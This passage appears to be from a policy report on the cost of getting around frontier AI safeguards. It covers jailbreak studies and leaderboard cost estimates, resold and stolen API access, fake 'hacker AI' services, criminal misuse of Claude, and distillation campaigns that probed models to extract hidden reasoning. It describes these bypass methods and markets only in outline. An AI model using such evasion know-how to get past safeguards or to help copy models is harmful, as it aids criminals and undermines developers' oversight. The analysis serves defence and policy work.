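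Within days of Fable 5's launch, a security researcher publicly claimed to have broken its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not bypass its classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026), and the claim remains disputed. The bypass that led to the US government's June order was real, but Anthropic classed it as minor. At the end of June, the company said it still knew of no universal jailbreak of the model, and that testers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

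The Italian research institute AI4I tested the model with a much wider range of requests in *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), which covers 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and hundreds of thousands of automated attempts. AI4I checked each apparent success by a vote of three other AI models. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both resisted most attacks. Most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's answers, while disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked. A test that uses only fixed attacks can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

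### The same attacks on four models

Neither the institute's times nor Anthropic's tests allow a fair comparison between developers. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tried to provide one in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, an experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand, and the team tried all 1,500 on four models.

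The requests covered five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each combination was first tested on eight requests per subject, and only combinations that did well were tested on larger sets. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak for a subject if it worked on at least 75% of all 72 requests.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Average cost per jailbreak in the random search |
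|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,200 |

The $58 is the total spent on Grok 4.5 in the random search divided by the 63 jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of these may have been variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend to find the first one, allowing for near-duplicates. The estimate for cyber requests was $206 for Grok and $581 for Gemini. An attacker who tested every combination in full, instead of dropping weak ones early, would spend $954 for Grok and about $6,200 for Gemini. The models ranked in the same order whatever the assumptions.

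*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the average cost for cyber requests to Grok lower, at $24. It also overstates the $58 result by describing that sum as enough for an attack that worked in every subject. The paper counts a jailbreak if it works in any one of the five subjects, and the random search found no jailbreaks in biology for any model.

The $14,200 figure for the two strongest models is a statistical minimum, based on 1,000 random tries that all failed. If more than about 0.3% of the possible combinations worked, that many tries would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. An attacker who also searches at random should therefore expect to try at least about 330 combinations, and Timm and colleagues calculated what that would cost. Twice as many failed tries would have roughly doubled the figure, even with the same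 safeguards. The minimum applies only to random search, and an attacker with a better method could spend less.

FAR.AI's data give some support to the institute's view that investment makes the difference. The testers also sent the requests without a jailbreak and recorded how many each company's systems blocked before the model produced an answer. All four companies blocked at least 80% of the biology requests. For cyber requests, Anthropic blocked every one and OpenAI blocked 81% of the more technical set and 94% of the other, while Google and xAI blocked none. This early blocking can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI stopped very few chemical requests this way and GPT-5.6 Sol still held. Without a jailbreak, Grok gave a harmful answer to 15 of 180 technical requests when each was tried ten times, and three of those 15 were about cyberattacks.

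Newer models are not always safer. Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the random search found more for Grok 4.5 overall. Anthropic and OpenAI had also done better with their previous models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, neither of which yielded a universal jailbreak in this test.

FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards based on the exercise. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of these common jailbreaks can reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only defences that several developers already use and have publicly described. Timm and colleagues stress that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure, but that a model that fails it has weaknesses that better engineering could have prevented.

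The strongest developers needed more than a year to get this far. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that in 2025 FAR.AI found critical flaws in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with their developers to reduce the risks. Google and xAI could plausibly catch up faster because they can now copy published methods.

The leaderboard probably undercounts jailbreaks. Human checks of a sample found that the automated grading missed 24% of the real successes and counted 2% of the failures as successes. FAR.AI also left out all attacks that adapt to the model's answers. This may be why it found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8, while Anthropic's own adaptive attacks succeeded against the same model more than half the time. The two tests used different tasks and definitions of success, so their results don't contradict each other, but a better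 attacker could still break a model that has no universal jailbreak on the leaderboard. FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were correct either, so some of the 448 jailbreaks of Grok may have produced answers that were convincing but wrong.

### Results since August 2026

Little public evidence has appeared since the summer on how much time and money a bypass takes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Critical is the highest of five bands on a scale that Anthropic drafted in July, so there could still have been a jailbreak in the band below. The safeguards had also changed by then. Fable 5.1 lets any customer look for flaws in source code, and it blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch.

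The AI Security Institute's red team published several pieces on monitoring systems and model behaviour between July and November, but none on new bypass times. FAR.AI ran its tests in July, before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went on sale, so the leaderboard doesn't show the cost of unlocking the hacking ability that Astra demonstrated on the institute's simulated network.

### Measured costs and criminal budgets

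The table converts the testers' time into dollars at about $108 an hour and compares the results with the budgets on RAND's scale of attackers. Staff at the AI Security Institute below the senior leadership can earn up to about $195,000 a year, according to The New York Times, and the hourly rate divides that salary by 1,800 working hours. The table also assumes one person working eight-hour days.

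| Test | Approximate cost | Who could afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 | $206 | A hobbyist (up to $1,000) |
| Universal cyber jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro | $581 | A hobbyist |
| Six hours to get hacking tips from ChatGPT | $650 | A hobbyist with an expert's skills |
| Five days to attack one Firefox flaw behind Fable's safeguards | $4,300 | A professional hacker (up to $10,000) |
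| 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 | $108,000 | A crime syndicate (up to $1 million) |

The first four amounts are trivial for a ransomware gang. They exclude the cost of acquiring the skills and tools, which matters a great deal to a beginner but much less to a group that already employs hackers. The Grok and Gemini figures are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone else, the figures show only which model is harder to break, not how much breaking it would cost.

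The last row is harder to interpret because the search failed. If bounty hunters had a constant chance per hour of finding a universal jailbreak, 1,000 hours without success would imply with 95% confidence that finding one takes at least about 330 hours on average, or about $36,000 at $108 an hour. The $50,000 search cost invented for the earlier profit example is compatible with this result, but so is a cost ten times higher. Assuming a constant chance also favors the defender, because attackers learn from their failures and some are much better than the average bounty hunter.

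The ten professionals in RAND's crime syndicate could put in about 4,500 hours over three months, for around $490,000 in wages. That is more than four times the effort of the public bounty, and no published test of Fable 5 has involved nearly as many hours. The tests suggest that a cheap universal jailbreak of the strongest safeguards is unlikely, but they can't rule out one that a syndicate could afford.

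### Bans, patience and weaker models

The figures above are probably too low, because they leave out the time and money an attacker would spend replacing closed accounts. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to measure its prices. A search of 330 combinations with eight requests each would take more than 2,600 harmful requests, and many of the failures would leave a record. If the developer closed an account after every 100 such requests, the attacker would need at least 26 accounts, each with a new identity and means of payment. Unlike testers who have the developer's permission, a criminal has to search slowly enough to avoid notice or keep buying accounts.

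Tests usually end once the tester succeeds, so they measure the time and money needed to find a bypass but not how long the bypass keeps working, which matters just as much to the attacker's profit.

Attackers also have advantages that the tests leave out. The institute had about two days with Fable 5 before the launch, whereas a criminal can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale. Criminals also may not need a universal jailbreak. The public bounty produced two jailbreaks that each worked on a specific task, and one like that could be enough for a gang whose business depends on a single task. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that the protections slow attackers down but are unlikely to stop those with the time, money and motivation to keep testing.

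Attackers can also choose which model to attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so the security of the whole field depends heavily on its weakest leading models. Some of these alternatives are open-weight, so their developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that an old, publicly known bypass worked unchanged on one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

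Switching to a model with a weaker safeguard helps an attacker only if that model can do the job. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the institute's simulated network. FAR.AI tested whether models would answer, not how useful they would be to a criminal. If every leading model can do a task, an attacker can choose the one with the weakest safeguard and bypass it for perhaps a few hundred dollars. If only one or two models can do it, the attacker has to get past their safeguards or find an account that already has approved access.

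## Resold and stolen access: evidence from illicit markets

The estimates in the previous section left out the cost of replacing banned accounts. Replacement accounts are for sale, and their prices give a rough idea of what a ban costs an attacker. Most other kinds of access to the leading models are for sale too. The best-documented buyers are people in China, whom US developers refuse to serve because of where they live, but criminals also buy and sell access.

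### Resellers in China

OpenAI and Anthropic bar people in mainland China from using their models, but a large resale trade supplies them anyway. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were resellers. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes resellers that advertise openly on the code-sharing site GitHub, the shopping site Taobao and the messaging app Telegram, and take payment in yuan over WeChat or Alipay.

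Observers call these businesses transfer stations, relays or proxy services, and they all work in much the same way. The customer's request goes to the reseller's server, which passes it to the model through an account registered abroad and sends back the answer. The developer sees only the reseller's server and doesn't know who sent the request or where they are.

Most participants handle only one or two steps of the resale business. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes account merchants who acquire accounts in bulk, resellers who run the servers and collect the money, and smaller resellers who buy wholesale and sell to individuals. When Anthropic suspends one operator, that operator's suppliers and customers remain, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours.

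In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian reports, partly from informal conversations, that agents now recruit people in poorer countries to pass such checks in person. Iris scans taken from people in Cambodia and Kenya had earlier sold on a black market for under $30 each. If a verified identity costs about as much, the check adds very little to the price of an account that dozens of customers share.

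Anthropic's enforcement has still had some effect. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that people in China can generally maintain a ChatGPT account on their own, but Claude users who take the same precautions are often suspended without warning. Many of them now pay a reseller instead. The bans made it harder for individuals to evade the restriction, but a reseller can spread the extra work over all its customers.

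Most of the customers seem to have ordinary reasons for buying. Qian lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) adds start-ups and mid-sized software companies looking for cheap access, and some larger buyers who want answers for distillation. Lenhard, who came across the trade while working as a software engineer, was surprised by how mature it was, with price-comparison sites, affiliate programmes and customer-support groups.

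The best count of resellers' relay servers comes from Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic for security threats. Its researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning and later found more than 80,000, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026). More than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to a group of 304 relays hosted in the United States, and those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes over eight days in late August. The group averaged about 13 addresses per relay, so many relays are probably small. However, a whole office can share one address, and the researchers couldn't read the requests.

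Demand seems to rise when a new model comes out. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports that payments from cryptocurrency wallets with suspected links to China rose above normal levels in the days after US model launches. This fits the earlier argument that a restriction is most worth getting around just after a jump in capability. But Chainalysis could not confirm the cause, and only 40 of the 100 services it surveyed accept cryptocurrency.

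### Hijacked accounts and computing

Some resellers pay for their accounts, while others sell stolen access. A company's software connects to a model using a key, which works like a password, and anyone who steals the key can use the model at the company's expense. Security companies call this LLMjacking, after the large language models (LLMs) behind products such as Claude and ChatGPT.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated several of these thefts in 2026 (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *The Rise of LLMJacking*, 2026). The victims included banks, retailers, technology companies and transport firms. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. Google has also begun to see criminals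 divide the work, with some breaking in and others pooling the stolen keys and selling subscriptions.

One of these subscription services, Jet Night, advertised unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. Antipov (2026) reports in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* that an attacker in this case sent more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours. Google estimated that use through Jet Night cost the victim almost $1 million. The service would have needed more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to earn that much, so its price had almost nothing to do with the cost of computing.

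Other security companies describe similar cases. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, has seen thieves use stolen keys in a reseller's service within minutes, and one such theft led to nearly $1 million in charges before the victim noticed. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a campaign that found poorly protected AI systems, checked that they worked and resold access to them. Pillar recorded about 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026 and traced the campaign to one person with several aliases, according to Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*. These companies sell protection against such thefts and describe the worst cases they see, so the figures are a poor guide to a typical theft.

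Hackers also break into company servers and install their own AI models there. They must already have a model's weights to do this, so it doesn't bypass any access restriction. But the hackers don't pay for the computing, which would remove that cost from the earlier calculation about attacks on households. They would still have to pay to find victims and collect money.

### What the discounts mean

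Observers of quite different parts of the trade have found very large discounts:

| Observer | What was on sale | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Qian | Claude, through resellers in China | 70–90% below the official price |
| Lenhard | US models, through the ten cheapest of 49 resellers | 94–98% below the official price |
| Google's researchers | Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on criminal markets | Up to 97% below the official price |
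| Antipov | "Unlimited" use through Jet Night | About $60 a month |

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, gave the 97% figure in an interview with the Financial Times. The newspaper reported it on 26 September 2026, according to Sina's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026). Some sellers also guarantee access by sending the buyer new login details for free if the developer closes the first account, according to 龙's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese account of the interview.

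One reseller offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan (roughly $60), about 2% of the official price. Lenhard mistakenly gives the rate as $0.13 of usage per dollar spent, but 0.13 is the price in yuan of each dollar of credit.

The simplest explanation for such prices is that evasion is cheap. If competition keeps prices close to the sellers' costs, a reseller who charges 10% of the official price can get an account, disguise the customer and replace banned accounts for less than that. Part of the saving comes from the developers' own pricing. Resellers collect free trial credits, use educational discounts and split one $200 monthly subscription among several people. Splitting a subscription saves money because it costs far less than the same usage bought by the token.

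Theft can explain even lower prices. Unit 42 argues that nobody can make money by buying tokens at full price and selling them at a discount, so many resellers turn to stolen keys. Qian found it hard to tell how much of the supply is stolen. A low price for stolen access shows that the keys' owners protect them badly, but it is weak evidence of how well the developer's restrictions work.

The reseller may also earn money from the customer's data. Every request and answer passes through its server, and records of skilled programmers working with Claude are useful for training other models. Several Chinese developers have said that resellers offer cheap access only to attract customers and make their real profit from the records. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* describes selling these records as an established part of the business, but Qian says that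 nobody has verified whether resellers systematically collect and sell them. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* points out that Qian's account rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

Finally, customers may not get the advertised model. Qian reports that researchers at CISPA, a German information security centre, audited 17 resellers and found widespread substitution of weaker models. Access sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a set of medical questions, while Gemini-2.5 scored about 84% through Google's official service. A customer who pays 10% of a leading model's price may save nothing if the reseller supplies an inferior one.

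These explanations can all be true of the same reseller, so a 90% discount doesn't mean that the restriction adds only 10% to anyone's costs. The prices are more useful for estimating what an account ban costs the buyer. The most expensive individual plans for ChatGPT and Claude cost up to $200 a month, which a 97% discount would reduce to $6. At that price, the 26 accounts in the previous section's example of a jailbreak search would cost $156, or only $6 if the seller honoured a promise of free replacements. Even $156 is about 1% of the $14,200 minimum that Timm and colleagues estimated for the search itself.

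The real cost to an attacker is probably higher. Resellers who share an account among many customers lose money when one customer gets it closed, so they have good reason to drop anyone whose requests keep causing bans. An attacker who has unknowingly tested a jailbreak on a substituted model may also find that it fails on the real one. Even so, bans on ordinary accounts look like a minor expense for a well-funded attacker. Bans on vetted accounts should hurt much more, because the attacker would have to find another approved organisation to impersonate or corrupt. The products that observers of the reseller market mention, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are available to any buyer in a permitted country.

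### Action against sellers

Microsoft brought the best-known case against sellers of stolen access. In December 2024 it sued ten unnamed people in a US federal court in Virginia, and the court let it seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It alleged that the group, which it calls Storm-2139, had used exposed customer credentials to reach AI services, altered what those services would do, and resold access with instructions for making banned content, including fake intimate images of celebrities. Microsoft said some members of the group began to blame one another after the seizure.

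That case had advantages that a case against a Chinese reseller may lack. Microsoft could point to customers whose accounts the group had broken into, and the group depended on a website that a US court could act against. Dagher and colleagues argue that the US government also has the tools to go after resellers who serve China, but the legal position probably differs between resellers. Using stolen keys or stolen credit cards is a crime in most countries. Sharing a paid subscription with customers in Beijing breaks the developer's terms of service but is less clearly a crime. Chainalysis describes the bans on Chinese users as US export controls, but they are mainly the developers' own rules.

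Team Cymru gave the addresses it found to the affected AI companies, which can block them. Shutting down the resellers' relays would be slow, because the first 10,867 were spread across 457 networks and the largest hosting company had only about 11% of them. Any relays a host removed could reappear elsewhere under new addresses.

Payments are another possible target. Resellers that take cryptocurrency mostly take stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, and the issuers of the main ones can freeze them. Freezes would inconvenience some resellers, but 60% of the resellers in the Chainalysis survey don't take cryptocurrency, and the others could switch to WeChat and Alipay, over which US authorities have little control.

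The Chinese government could do much more to stop resale. Qian notes that selling an unregistered AI service in China is already illegal, and that doing so becomes riskier as the business grows. But the authorities leave most small resellers alone and currently have little interest in keeping Chinese developers from using advanced US models.

Theft from companies should be easier to reduce, because the victims want it to stop. Unit 42 recommends spending limits, alerts for unusual use and keys that expire quickly. Many AI services don't limit spending by default, because customers would complain if their software suddenly stopped working. According to Unit 42, victims have very little chance of recovering the money. Like the British banks in Anderson's comparison, an AI or cloud company that can bill the victim for stolen usage has little financial reason to prevent it. The risk of losing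 the customer may give it a stronger reason when the bill is $1 million.

### Do buyers also get past the safeguards?

Price lists, traffic measurements, payments and interviews agree fairly well, and together they are strong evidence that people evade regional bans in bulk. Evading a ban doesn't necessarily get buyers help with dangerous tasks. A reseller who forwards a request to the real Claude hides the customer's identity, but the model can still refuse, and the classifiers still screen the request and the answer.

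Resold access weakens safeguards that depend on knowing who the user is. Someone whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk can go through a reseller and appear as a customer with a clean record. Monitoring a user over weeks is also harder when many people share an account and each person's requests are spread over many accounts. Qian argues that a terrorist could plausibly use the same methods as a Chinese programmer to avoid being traced. This is a reasonable inference about anonymity, but Qian gives no example of a buyer who obtained dangerous help this way.

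Some sellers offer "hacker AI" that they say has no restrictions. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St Petersburg examined this market in a study published in December 2026. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that such services sell for $60 to $700 and that the researchers analysed the leaked source code of one of them. That service used an ordinary open-weight model from the French company Mistral, instructed to act as an AI without limits. It compiled its answers from public articles about cybersecurity and lacked the advertised ability to scan networks and generate viruses that change their form.

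More than 4,000 people had registered for the service, but only about 200 had paid. If each of them paid once, at a price within the range that the researchers found, the seller took in between $12,000 and $140,000. The seller didn't have to jailbreak any leading model to earn this. A fraudulent seller can therefore make good money without paying to find a jailbreak, and sellers of working jailbreaks have to compete with people who have almost no costs.

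Fakes like these unintentionally strengthen access restrictions somewhat. Buyers can't easily check the goods in advance or sue the seller afterwards, so they should be willing to pay less even for a jailbreak that works, which lowers what a seller can expect to earn from finding one. This effect is weakest with experienced criminals, who can test a service on a task they understand and probably know whom to trust. The evidence here also comes from only one leaked service, and incompetent operators may be more likely to have their code leaked.

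The Storm-2139 case is better evidence that sellers can offer a working bypass together with stolen access. According to Microsoft, customers used the service to make sexual images that its filters were supposed to block. But image generators and their filters in 2024 are a poor guide to how well a 2026 model's cyber safeguards would hold.

More recently, the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and recorded what people sent to it. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people looking for usable models or trying out stolen keys. In one case, the operators instructed the model to find targets, break into them, steal data and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000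 steps and without asking a human. They included a jailbreak in case the model belonged to a commercial developer. The decoy had no model behind it, so nobody knows whether the jailbreak would have worked or how far the attack would have got.

### What criminals did with their access

Developers' misuse reports are more relevant evidence because they describe people who used AI models to commit actual crimes. In its August report, Anthropic (2025) describes an extortion case and several kinds of fraud, including a shop for stolen payment cards, a chatbot for romance scams and a service that created false identities.

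In the extortion case, an attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into organisations and steal their data. The attacks hit at least 17, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, according to Particle News' *Anthropic details AI-driven extortion spree as it tightens safeguards on Claude*. The attacker also used Claude to analyse the victims' finances and help set the ransom demands, which ranged from about $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, shared technical details with the authorities and built a new classifier to catch similar activity.

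Nobody has published how much the victims paid. A single payment of $75,000, the bottom of the range, would have more than covered the $50,000 search in the earlier example. The case also shows the weakness of detecting misuse only after the fact. Anthropic's new classifier may have stopped the next attacker sooner, but this attacker had already reached 17 organisations.

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described new operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included financially motivated criminals, suspected state hackers and companies that sell spyware. CyberScoop highlights a group of Chinese undergraduates who ran what amounted to a workshop for exploits, and data breaches by people affiliated with the extortion group ShinyHunters. Anthropic considers criminals who use AI to work faster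 and against more targets, at every stage of an attack, more dangerous than AI that develops exploits in large numbers.

These cases show that some profit-seeking criminals got useful help from Claude despite its safeguards, but not that they bought their access from a reseller or used a universal jailbreak. Many steps in a fraud or extortion scheme look like ordinary work, such as summarising a company's accounts or writing a polite letter, and a model may help with them without anyone bypassing its safeguards.

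Apart from one distillation case, all the misuse cases in the 2026 report involved Anthropic's less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than Fable or a Mythos-class model. This is weak evidence that the stronger restrictions on those two work, because Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three of the nine months the report covers. Criminals may also have been satisfied with the older models, which were good enough for 17 break-ins in 2025.

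Misuse reports cover only people a developer has caught, and Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were notable and new rather than typical. A criminal who made few, unremarkable requests would probably not appear. The reports therefore can't show what share of criminals the safeguards stop, or whether that share is rising. The Positive Technologies study has the same limitation, although it draws on more sources. It collected 55 documented cases of AI use in cyberattacks, and a model acted with little or no human direction in only five of them. Some of those five were legitimate research or tests that went out of control.

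A developer's ban also doesn't show that the person behind the account has stopped. Someone who loses an account can buy another for a few dollars, switch to a different developer or download an open-weight model. Positive Technologies puts the best open-weight models 5 to 13 months behind closed models in cyber tasks, a delay that might not matter to an extortionist whose business already works.

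## Copying by rival companies: evidence from distillation campaigns

Rival AI companies, which have far more money than most criminals, also use resellers. They want answers in bulk to train their own models on, a practice called distillation. US developers have documented these campaigns in more detail than any other attempt to get around their restrictions, naming the companies and counting the accounts and requests.

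### Why copying is cheap

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A company that distils a competitor's model avoids much of the work of producing good training material. To teach a model to program, for example, a developer needs many tasks with correct solutions and a way to grade the model's attempts. It can pay experts and run its own experiments, or it can use a stronger model to produce both the solutions and the grades.

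If an exchange consists of 1,000 tokens sent and 2,000 received, it costs 11 cents at Claude Fable 5's list price of $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million received. At that rate, 16 million exchanges would cost about $1.8 million, or $180,000 through a reseller with a 90% discount. Long programming tasks use many more tokens, so the real bill could easily be ten times higher. Even then, it would be small next to the billions that leading US developers spend on computing for training, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

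A company that distils a model also keeps the answers it has collected as training data, even after the developer bans it. By contrast, someone who rents out a jailbreak stops earning when the developer fixes it. Fast detection therefore limits how much a rival can copy, but doesn't make the earlier copying unprofitable.

### Anthropic's February 2026 account

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, or nearly 700 per account. At the $6 estimated earlier for a heavily discounted account, 24,000 accounts would cost $144,000. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of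 unrelated customers.

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about programming and using software tools. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, on a wider range of subjects, including data analysis and operating a computer. DeepSeek had just over 150,000, but some of them were unusually useful for training. It had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria and write inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid subjects that China censors.

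Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Most individual requests looked harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The campaigns stood out because tens of thousands of similar prompts arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. To identify the companies, Anthropic compared internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. Anthropic has "high confidence" in these attributions and says other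 companies saw some of the same activity. It has published its conclusions but not the underlying records.

### Bigger campaigns after the disclosure

Anthropic responded with classifiers that look for distillation, tools that detect coordinated accounts, and stricter checks on the educational, start-up and security-research accounts that fraudsters had exploited most. It also shared technical details with other developers and cloud providers. In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, and most of its counts were much higher than in February:

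| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
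| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | None | No figure |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports that Anthropic told the US Senate in June that Alibaba had used those accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. The later count, for a partly overlapping period, was five times as high, so either the campaign grew very quickly or Anthropic had missed much of it.

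The companies also found ways to collect answers without sending the repetitive prompts that had given them away. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, while its customers believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges.

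Forwarded requests from real customers are varied, so they should be harder to distinguish from ordinary use. In September, Martindale (2026) judged in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that developers may be able to stop direct campaigns fairly simply, but that buying other people's conversations remains elusive. Forwarding has a drawback for the companies that do it, however, because it exposes their customers' secrets to an American competitor. The requests DeepSeek forwarded included working login details for a Russian government database.

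Other US developers have described similar activity. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written software to collect its models' answers and had disguised their access through third parties. Google reported that attempts to copy its Gemini models had increased over the previous year. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign that began in early July and targeted its models' protected reasoning, the working notes a model produces before its final answer. OpenAI hides these notes because they help a rival reproduce the model's abilities. It attributed a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, though CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this.

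### What the countermeasures achieved

Account bans have had little lasting effect. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. According to the security association ASIS International, a House committee report from April 2026 found that Chinese users and companies kept their access through resellers and foreign intermediaries after US developers tightened their controls.

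Searching for a way around a technical defence can also be cheap. Anthropic describes a company that tried more than 12,000 different requests to see which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the company used the few successes to launch a larger campaign. At 11 cents each, the 12,000 requests would have cost about $1,300.

Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts and act against all of those accounts together. It can also demand proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full text. Another protection for the reasoning came with Fable 5.1 in September, too recently for Anthropic to measure its effect in its report.

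In the most encouraging case for Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber skills before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards degraded the results so much. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US developer's leading model, expressly because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. Fable's safeguards deterred a well-funded company, but that company had easy alternatives. FAR.AI's argument that attackers move to the leading model with the weakest safeguards seems to apply to rival companies too.

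The countermeasures may also have slowed some Chinese developers. Zhipu planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but did not. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. That claim rests on one anonymous source, and the delay had other causes. The new US rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November and could push the release into 2027. Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment and released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the following week.

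Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, but only if it loses all its computing power abroad. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes simultaneous pressure from chip rules and distillation defences. Their effects will be hard to separate, because a company with fewer chips can train fewer models of its own and make less use of copied answers.

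Stronger defences may also inconvenience legitimate customers. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told US senators in April that developers have to trade off preventing misuse in general, including distillation, against making their products easy to access (Toner, 2026). The US security agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, to make the answers less valuable. If a developer suspects the wrong account, an honest customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

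### Accusations from Washington, but few penalties

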